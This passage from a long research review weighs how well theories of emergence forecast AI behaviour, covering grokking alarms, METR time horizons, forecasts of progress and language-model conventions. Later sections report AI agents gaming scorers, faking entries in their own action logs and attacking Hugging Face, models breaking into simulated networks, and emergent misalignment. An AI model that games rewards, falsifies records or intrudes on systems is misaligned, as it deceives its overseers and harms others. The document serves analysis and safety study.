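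The theory also failed to predict when the models would learn to put scrambled descriptive sentences back in order. The point in training at which they learned this grew as the number of properties raised to the power 1.5, increasing by a factor of 4.2 over the same range. When the researchers doubled the number of entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2, and they have no explanation for either exponent.

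### A warning 975 steps ahead

Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts the same moment for every run with the same settings. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to forecast individual runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed between runs. A model counted as having learned to copy when it gave each token in a random sequence about seven times as much probability the second time the sequence appeared. The models reached this point between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

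The alarm went off when a previous-token head, the first half of the copying circuit, reached a set strength. This happened 825 to 1,125 steps before the model learned to copy, with a median of 975 steps, about 15% of the time the skill took to appear. In runs where the alarm went off earlier, the model tended to learn to copy earlier (rank correlation 0.977). An alarm based on the loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, ranked the runs equally well but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice.

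A simpler baseline is to assume that a new run will learn the skill within the range of times seen in past runs. That forecast can be made before training starts, but the range is 1,750 steps wide. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the true time in all of the other 15.

Howe then finalized the rule, recorded it and the pass marks in a public repository, and trained new networks to test it. To measure false alarms, Howe also trained "blocked" networks that could not learn to copy, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. Studies of tipping points have often lacked comparison cases like these.

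| Test | What was new | Runs inside the forecast interval | False alarms on blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs | Only the random seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third blind test, with a revised rule | A different learning rate | 5 of 5 | None |

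Howe revised the rule because the gap between the alarm and the skill was not always close to 975 steps. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. But across 80 runs, the alarm typically came about 84% of the way to the skill, so the new rule multiplied the time of the alarm by 1.11 and 1.36 to get the two ends of the interval in which it predicted the skill would appear.

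For an alarm at step 5,500, the revised rule gives a range from about 6,100 to 7,500. That is nearly as wide as the range of the original 30 runs, so the rule is mainly useful when the settings are new and past runs can't be used as a guide. Five successes are also weak evidence of reliability, because an interval that contained only 80% of runs would still contain all five about a third of the time.

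### The language that fooled the alarm

Howe's alarm depends on previous-token heads being useful mainly for copying. To violate this assumption, Howe designed a language in which the next token depended partly on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head was useful even in a network that could never learn to copy. As Howe had predicted, the simple alarm went off in all ten blocked runs.

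The revised alarm went off only when the head had formed and the model also showed the first signs of copying. It never went off in the ten blocked runs. In ten normal runs, the alarms came in exactly the same order as the learning times, with a median of 1,900 steps' notice. Neither signal was enough alone, since early signs of copying also caused temporary false alarms in two of the normal runs.

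The appropriate rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, and Howe describes the false-alarm rate as "certified". Even if those runs were a random sample of possible cases, a true rate as high as 9% would be consistent with this result. They were not, and the new language shows how much the rate depends on which blocked cases a researcher thinks to build.

Public models provide some support from outside the artificial languages. Howe examined saved copies of three families of open language models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2, and found that the previous-token head appeared before the ability to copy in each family. The five Pythia series all learned to copy between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues' formula puts the start of the change at about 0.8 billion tokens, which is close for such a simple rule but too early. Since each series is a single run, we can't tell from these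 models whether the alarm distinguishes early runs from late ones.

The study covers one skill in very small models, all trained on a single consumer graphics card. No outside body held the advance predictions, although the public record lets others check them. By the rule set out at the start, the credit belongs mainly to the researchers who study the inner workings of networks, because Howe knew which head to watch from their earlier description of the circuit.

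### Alarms that don't need a mechanism

A general alarm, which works without knowledge of the mechanism, would be far more useful. Howe tried one on grokking, and it initially gave 34,200 steps' notice. In a planned second test, it raised false alarms on new runs that never generalized. Howe concluded that the alarm had mostly been detecting changes the experimenter had made to training.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tested another general alarm in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They tracked the probabilities a network gave to correct answers, and raised the alarm when a simple model of the recent trend stopped fitting well. In new runs, the alarm went off before four of the five networks that grokked, a median of 1,068 steps ahead. It also went off in six of the 12 that didn't, so only four of its ten alarms were correct. In another set of runs,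 the same rule missed every network that grokked. Wang and colleagues say they are not offering a universal predictor.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a signal based on how the loss changes around the network's current parameters. Networks grokked in 12 of 13 runs on SCAN, a test of translating commands into actions, and the signal appeared before grokking in 11 of those 12. Because only one run didn't grok, the experiment can hardly measure false alarms.

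The signal also doesn't reliably predict when grokking will happen. It appeared after about 800 steps in fast runs that grokked at around step 1,700, and after about 3,000 steps in slow runs that grokked at around step 115,000. The paper's fitted formula for the number of steps between the signal and grokking gives about 140,000 for the slow runs, which would put the signal before training began.

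These results resemble the record on tipping points. Howe's specific alarm worked because earlier research had explained the skill's components. The general signals either raised too many false alarms or couldn't be properly tested because there were too few negative cases.

### "Phase transition" as theory and as description

Many papers on sudden learning use the language of physics. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter character-level model on Shakespeare with five random seeds. Between steps 230 and 250, several measures changed together while the loss fell smoothly. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different misspellings peaked and then fell sharply.

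Their main statistic is the variance of the number of correct words in each 21-word stretch, divided by the mean. This ratio started near 1 and later fell, while the same ratio for misspelled words did the reverse. Hong and Hong treat this swap as a signature of the transition, but it would happen even without a transition. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for misspelled ones. As accuracy rises from 10% to 90%, however slowly, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

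This doesn't explain the brief disturbance near step 250, which may reflect a real and rapid change. But Hong and Hong leave for future work the tests that would distinguish a phase transition from a simple threshold, including whether the change follows the expected pattern across systems of different sizes. They also had no theory that predicted step 250. They therefore use "phase transition" as a description, as Olsson and colleagues do when they compare the formation of induction heads to melting ice.

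In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether grokking is a phase transition in the physical sense. In physics, a true transition becomes sharper as the system grows, and the random fluctuations around it keep getting larger instead of levelling off. The networks learned addition on a clock, and the number of hours on the clock served as the size of the system. They trained 50 networks under each condition and measured how concentrated each network's internal activity was in a few main patterns. The change was sharper on larger clocks and stayed near the same point, where the training set contained about 40% of all possible sums.

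The fluctuations also grew in the way a transition requires. In the more detailed of two experiments, a power law fitted their growth much better than a curve that levels off. That comparison covered only six clock sizes, the largest with 397 hours, and tested only one simple alternative. Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the transition was continuous, like the loss of magnetism in hot iron, or a true jump.

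Even if later work confirms this result, it is about how much data a network needs, not when it will grok. Bi and colleagues measured their networks at the end of training. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) examines timing, using ideas from self-organized criticality. Its signal peaks at most ten passes through the training data before or after grokking, so the peak marks the change but gives little or no warning. The paper also acknowledges that its data cover too narrow a range to fit a reliable power law to any one network size.

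Of these studies, the one by Lubana and colleagues comes closest to using a phase transition as a theory of when a network learns a skill, because it predicts how that moment changes with the data.

### What frontier developers would need

Large models form induction heads so early in training that forecasting them has little practical value. A developer would rather have warning of a skill such as breaking into computer systems. Researchers would first have to find a precursor to that skill, and Howe notes that most worrying capabilities have no known precursor. They would then have to show that the precursor appears before the skill in models of several sizes, and that blocking it prevents or delays the skill.

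Developers would also need blocked models, including some in which the precursor serves another purpose, as it did in the language that set off a false alarm in Howe's work. They can't afford to train many such models at full size, so they would have to estimate the false-alarm rate and the forecast interval from smaller ones. Howe's results don't show that either estimate would hold for a much larger model, or for one whose training later switches to reinforcement learning.

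In a convincing test, researchers would define the alarm before a large run begins, register the definition with an outside body, and compare the alarm's forecast with one based on past runs and one based on the loss. If Howe's 84% figure held for a skill that appeared on day 60 of training, the alarm would go off around day 51, leaving nine days to test the model, tighten security or pause the run.

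## Did expecting sudden jumps improve forecasts of AI progress?

Nobody has a tested way to warn of sudden jumps in the largest models' abilities, so people who forecast overall AI progress have relied on two cruder methods. Some extend the trend of recent years. Others, including Steinhardt, expect trends to break and allow for abilities that no earlier model had. For 2023 to 2026, the first method implied steady improvement at the old rate. The second implied at least one sharp break, but Steinhardt didn't say when it would happen or how large it would be.

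### The length of task a model can finish

To compare the two habits, we need a measure of progress that covers several years. Most benchmarks don't, because models soon reach nearly perfect scores on them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure that does, called the time horizon. Most of them worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. A person needs a few seconds for the shortest, such as picking out a certain type of file from four file names, and about 30 hours for the longest.

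The team timed skilled people on most of the tasks and recorded how often each of 13 models succeeded. For each model they then fitted an S-shaped curve, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as their horizon. The curve therefore gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% chance on a ten-minute task, 50% on a 50-minute task and 20% on a task of just over four hours.

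The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. It also shows that the results behind a smooth curve can be uneven. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

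Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, it would reach one month of human work (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January 2026 with 228 tasks and found the same rate for the whole period, but a much faster rate for recent years. The last column below extends each trend to the end of 2026, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours in late November 2025.

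| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 41 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 109 hours |

A forecaster who extends the trend still has to choose which trend to extend, and the resulting forecasts differ more than fivefold. Changing the tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because the new estimates were lower for GPT-4 and higher for recent models such as GPT-5.

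### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In February 2026 it put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the 95% interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve most of the longest tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By May, METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

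In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker where success depended on judgement. When the models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

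Progress was still fast on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was just under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so the best models passed through most of this easier range between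 early 2023 and early 2025. A modest gain in ability during those years could have looked like a sudden jump. But the easier range can't explain the horizon's later rise to five hours, which took about nine more months.

The growth rate is better established than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

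### The break in 2024

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the time horizon, Epoch's own general capabilities index, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It scored each curve mainly on its errors over the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the test.

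Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit their results best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no break in its trend, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

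People who had expected trends to break were right about this period. But an emergent ability in the scaling sense comes from making models larger, and the main changes in 2024 were in how developers trained and ran them. Developers did much more reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning and used more computing power for each answer. The measures that sped up also consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. Developers had not focused on conditions like WeirdML's.

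Large models may still have been necessary, because reinforcement learning needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally, and smaller models might not have. To test this, researchers would have to give models of several sizes the same reinforcement learning. Epoch compared released models that differed in many ways, so it could not separate the effect of size from that of reinforcement learning. For now, a new training method is a better explanation of the break than emergence with scale.

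The two lines were also fitted in hindsight. No outside forecaster could have fitted a line to reasoning models at the start of 2024, because developers had not released any.

### Forecasts made in advance

In 2025, expecting a jump made some forecasts less accurate. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. The seven-month trend would have given about 80 minutes, which was too low but closer than eight hours.

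In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. He thought a one-time bump from OpenAI's o3 model might explain the extra speed. He roughly halved his probability that AI would fully automate AI research within three years, and predicted that the horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years.

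*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, included a faster-than-exponential curve for the length of tasks that AI could complete. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the curve put the length for 80% success at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Another noted that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on a coding benchmark by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%.

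In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, made the opposite error and forecast too low. She predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress might have been faster. In March, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026).

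We can compare these forecasts with the horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, which is a working week, or about 40 hours. The range in the second row comes from METR's two estimates of GPT-5's horizon.

| Forecast | Made in | Expected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 6 hours in November 2026 |
| Greenblatt's 170-day doubling from GPT-5 | August 2025 | 15 to 24 hours in November 2026 |
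| Long-run trend, as calculated by Cotra | January 2026 | Just under 20 hours at the end of 2026 |
| Cotra's first forecast | January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 |
| Cotra's revised forecast | March 2026 | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 |

Only the first forecast is clearly wrong, and Kwa and colleagues had warned that the trend might have sped up in 2024. If the 40-hour figure is uncertain by even a factor of two, we can't reliably rank the others, and newer models may already have longer horizons. So far, Cotra's original forecast, which followed the long-run trend with a modest allowance for recent faster progress, is the closest. Her revision relied heavily on one noisy measurement and is about as far off as the long-run trend, but in the other direction.

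*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth in the time horizon, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. The slowdown has not appeared, since doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, but the forecast extends through 2027.

Even forecasters who expected progress to accelerate may have underestimated it. In November 2026, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that progress at the company was about twice as fast as in the past. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated for the AI Futures Project that AI itself had contributed a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up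 that large by November at less than 4%. They now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

The evidence for this miss is incomplete because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The published data also don't show how much of the change was a jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that the data fit a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before.

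### Benchmarks and everyday work

Most of these forecasts are about benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how well their models did work inside the companies. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam put the benchmark-based horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate, which implies that OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes.

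Naam converted the 26.7 hours from Epoch's general index, so it is not a METR measurement. Part of the gap may also come from how well the people being timed know the task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. METR bases its horizons on people new to a task. If OpenAI bases its horizons on its own experienced staff, this difference could account for much of the 33-fold gap.

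*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports Naam's view that high benchmark scores can mislead. Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two that score highest on its general index.

A constant gap between the two horizons would barely affect forecasts of the growth rate, because both would double equally often. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish this. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, though the tasks in their study were still tidier than most jobs. A forecast that AI will soon do a month of real work needs evidence about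 real work as well as a benchmark trend.

### A simulated network falls

The clearest jump of 2026 was in computer security. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break into them without human help. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a test on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

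Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It adds that the model ran without its usual safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. Real companies may therefore be harder to break into. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages, they don't explain why it failed and the newer models succeeded.

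A pass-or-fail score doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came. Breaking into a network takes many steps, so a small gain in reliability at each step could account for much of the jump, as with long sums. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and they don't show how much harder a network the model could break into.

The institute could make such jumps easier to forecast by publishing how far each model gets and how long it takes. If GPT-5.6 Sol got much further than its predecessors, the success of the next generation would look like the continuation of a trend. That success would still matter to anyone who defends a network, because an intruder who gets all the way in can do harm that one who gets most of the way can't.

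*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) also reports that the speed of progress caught the institute off guard. But its expectation can't be scored because it had no date or probability. A forecast of a 20% chance that a model would solve Zero Energy by December, for example, would have been easy to score.

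### Where expecting jumps helped

Expecting jumps was most useful as a reason to keep forecasts wide. The seven-month trend was too low by a factor of six or more within 20 months, and a forecaster who allowed for a break in the trend was more likely to include the actual result in their range. Expecting jumps is also a good reason to test every new model on tasks that the previous one failed, as the institute did.

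Expecting sudden jumps was less useful for predicting particular results. The leap that Greenblatt had thought possible by August 2025 didn't happen, and *AI 2027* forecast faster progress that year than occurred. Cotra's forecasts were more accurate with a small adjustment to the trend than with a large one.

None of these forecasters had recorded a dated prediction of the two clearest breaks, the arrival of reasoning models and the solving of Zero Energy. Steinhardt expected more phase transitions, which fits both breaks but would also have fit many other outcomes. The institute could begin to fill this gap by publishing the probability that a model will solve its next simulated network within six months, alongside an estimate based only on the trend.

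## Has the idea of emergence anticipated how AI models behave, alone and in groups?

In 2023 Steinhardt forecast more specifically how models would behave. In *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*, he argued that larger models would learn to deceive the people who train them and to plan towards long-term goals. He saw a more than 50% chance that both would lead to reward hacking in future models, which means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't want.

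### Deception at 91%

Steinhardt used two rules to decide which behaviours to expect. The first is that an ability will probably appear if it would lower a model's training loss, even when current models hardly show it. Planning fits this rule because people write with plans in mind, so a model that can represent plans will predict their text better. The second rule is that complex strategies tend to replace simple ones as models and their training data grow. For example, answering honestly could give way to fooling a human rater, which takes more skill because the model has to work out what the rater knows and is likely to check.

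He defined deception as misleading a supervisor, instead of doing the task, because this earns at least as much reward. The definition doesn't require any intent. He also gave a reason why deception might appear suddenly. Suppose raters give 6 points out of 7 to a good honest answer, 6.5 to a deception they don't notice and 1 to a deception they catch. If a model escapes detection with probability p, deception earns it on average

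6.5p + 1(1 − p)

which is more than 6 only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. A model that could fool raters 90% of the time would never try, while one that could do it 92% of the time always would. Steinhardt expected the real change to be less abrupt, because some questions make deception easier than others.

Later models have also hacked their rewards in this way. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes exploited or altered the code that scored its work. The most detailed evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents had received impossible exercises by mistake and looked for ways to fool the automated scorer.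 At least 20% of the agents studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained some faked entries, all on a small scale. One agent planned and assigned work for hundreds of others.

This broadly fits the forecast, although the agents were trying to fool a program, while Steinhardt had written about human supervisors. But the agents kept trying schemes that mostly failed, which doesn't fit the 91% threshold. The same arithmetic suggests they did so because an honest attempt at an impossible task also earns the lowest score, so even a small chance of fooling the scorer is worth taking. The arithmetic doesn't explain why some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but give the others useful information.

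Steinhardt deserves credit for naming the behaviours and giving a probability, but he gave no date, and the forecast was not very bold. He cited research from 2022 in which larger and longer-trained systems did more reward hacking, and other research in which it increased smoothly. Anyone who extended those trends would also have expected more reward hacking. The 2026 incident can't show that deception emerges with scale, because the investigators did not compare models of different sizes with the same training.

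### "Emergent misalignment"

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a behaviour that almost nobody had expected, and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without disclosing them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the team selected, and about 6% on a larger set fixed in advance. The effect almost disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a security class.

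Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual results highly surprising. This is better evidence of surprise than there is for most claims of emergence, though the team didn't ask for probabilities that could be scored.

The word "emergent" played no part in predicting the result. Here it means only that nobody had trained the model to give harmful answers in general, and that the result was a surprise. Neither fact would help a developer guess which other training data might have the same effect. The word doesn't refer to scale here, since the change came from a little extra training, not a larger model.

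Later work on the mechanism was more useful. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was associated with morally dubious characters in its training text. Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers more harmful, and weakening it made them less so. On this account, the model learns to act like a character who would hand over flawed code without a warning. That would explain why the security class made a difference, since someone helping to teach a class has a good reason to write such code.

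In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) came closer to a forecast. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question, before any narrow fine-tuning, and could use this to predict how well aligned its answers to each question would be afterwards. They also found that fine-tuning changed the activity in similar ways for training and test questions. Like Howe's alarm for copying, the prediction relied on information from inside the network.

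### The Naming Game

For groups of AI agents, complexity scientists had published a prediction long before there was any evidence. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006), asked how a large population could settle on one word for an object without a leader. Their model, the Naming Game, is an agent-based model with very simple agents, who start with no words. In each game, the computer picks a speaker and a hearer at random:

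1. The speaker says a word it knows for the object, chosen at random, or invents one if it knows none.
2. If the hearer doesn't know the word, it adds the word to its list.
3. If the hearer does know the word, both agents delete every other word from their lists.

Here is a possible sequence for four agents, A to D.

| Game | Speaker and hearer | Word | Does the hearer know it? | Lists afterwards |
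|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | blip (new) | No | A: blip; B: blip |
| 2 | C to D | zorp (new) | No | C: zorp; D: zorp |
| 3 | A to C | blip | No | C: zorp, blip |
| 4 | C to B | blip | Yes | C: blip; B: blip |
| 5 | B to D | blip | No | D: zorp, blip |
| 6 | A to D | blip | Yes | Everyone: blip |

If C had said "zorp" to D in game 4, the group might have settled on "zorp". The model therefore predicts that the group will agree on a word, but not which word.

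In a population of N agents, about N/2 different words circulate at first. Suppose each agent knows w of them. The hearer then knows the speaker's word with a probability of about 2w/N. A failed game adds one word to the population, and a successful one removes about 2w, because both agents clear their lists. Gains and losses balance when (2w/N) × 2w is about 1, which gives

w ≈ √N / 2

or about 16 words per agent in a population of 1,000. After this peak, one word rapidly takes over.

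In a population of N agents, the number of games needed for agreement grows as N^1.5, but the length of the final switch from mostly failing to mostly succeeding grows only as N^1.25. If the population becomes 16 times larger, agreement takes 64 times as many games and the switch takes 32 times as many, so the switch takes up half as large a share of the process. Larger populations agree more sharply in this relative sense, but each agent plays about twice as many games during the switch. The second exponent is derived partly from a number measured in simulations.

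Economists had already argued that conventions can arise without a leader. So by the rule set out at the start, complexity science's own contribution is explaining how agreement depends on population size and on who meets whom.

### Naming a face

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, tested the second of these with people. They showed pairs of players the same picture of a face and asked each player to name it. Players earned money if they gave the same name and lost money if they didn't. They then switched partners. Nobody knew how many people were playing or had any incentive to make the whole group agree.

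The model predicted that the pattern of contacts would matter. In every trial with groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, one name had spread to over 60% of players by round 12 and to everyone between rounds 20 and 22. In other groups, each player could meet only four fixed neighbours, either nearby on a ring or chosen at random. These groups never agreed within 25 rounds, and on average only a third of the players used the most popular name, because early success with neighbours had led players to stick with competing local names.

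The groups in which anyone could meet anyone also reached agreement when the researchers doubled their size to 48. This was a successful prediction, because the theory came first and the three kinds of group could have behaved alike. But the experiment didn't test whether agreement comes more sharply in larger populations. By the 2006 formula, doubling the population reduces the share of the process taken up by the switch to agreement by only 16%, which would be hard to detect in a few trials.

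### Language models play

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; journal version 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play a similar game. Groups of 24 copies of the same model chose from ten letters, and each copy gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each copy could see its last five games, but the prompt didn't mention a wider group. For three of the four models, the group agreed on a letter by round 15. Groups of Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 also agreed.

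The Naming Game had predicted this agreement, and its success curve roughly matched the models'. This wasn't a severe test of the Naming Game, though, because the prompt told each agent to maximize its points, and matching was the only way to earn them.

In the basic Naming Game, every word has the same chance of winning. More surprisingly, these groups favoured certain letters, even when a single agent with no history showed no preference. The researchers traced the cause using a version with only two letters, Q and M. The table shows how Llama 3.1 chose after different histories.

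| What the agent remembers | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| It chose M and met Q, then chose Q and met M | 85% |
| It chose Q and met M, then chose M and met Q | 55% |

The last two histories are the same except that the letters are swapped, so the last figure would be 15% if the model treated the letters alike. But the model responds to failure differently depending on the letters involved, which gives M a small lead that the group then amplifies. By an agent's third game, the overall chance of choosing M was already 56%.

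Flint Ashery and colleagues describe this as a group bias that can arise without individual bias. That is true if we test individuals only on their first move. But each model already has the asymmetry, which shows up as soon as we give it the right history, so the group makes an existing bias matter.

The researchers also tested how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a convention. Earlier theories had put this share at 10% to 40% of the population, and an experiment with people had found about 25%. In the language-model groups it ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any stubborn agents at all. The theories were right that a tipping point usually exists, but they were little help in predicting where it would be.

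### From two agents to ten thousand

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, examined what happens as the group grows. They used four models and 11 pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive. Running thousands of live models would have cost too much, so they measured how likely each model was to choose each word in every possible state of its memory. With two words and five remembered games, there are only 1,365 states. After checking that the method closely matched live models, they used these probabilities to simulate large groups.

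In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen a model's initial preference, create one where it had none, or reverse it. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences. The basic Naming Game often predicted the wrong strength of bias, even with each model's initial preference added. Its predictions were closest for Phi, but still far off for five of the 11 pairs.

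Larger groups were more predictable. Beyond a certain size, a group that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so even a slight bias toward one word is enough to decide it. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 51% of the time gives a majority of heads in only about 54% of sets of 25 tosses, but in about 98% of sets of 10,000.

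For very large groups, Flint and colleagues could replace the simulation with equations for the share of agents in each memory state. This is emergence in the coarse-graining sense, because the equations predict the group's choice without following any particular agent. But the forecast depends on detailed measurements of the individual model. The general theory of conventions could not predict which word would win.

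People may show a similar effect. Big Think's *Why large groups of people often come to the same conclusions* describes an experiment in which 1,480 people sorted symbols into categories, in pairs or in groups of up to 50. Categories varied widely from one small group to another, while large groups ended up with nearly identical systems. Damon Centola, one of the researchers, said the team had predicted this.

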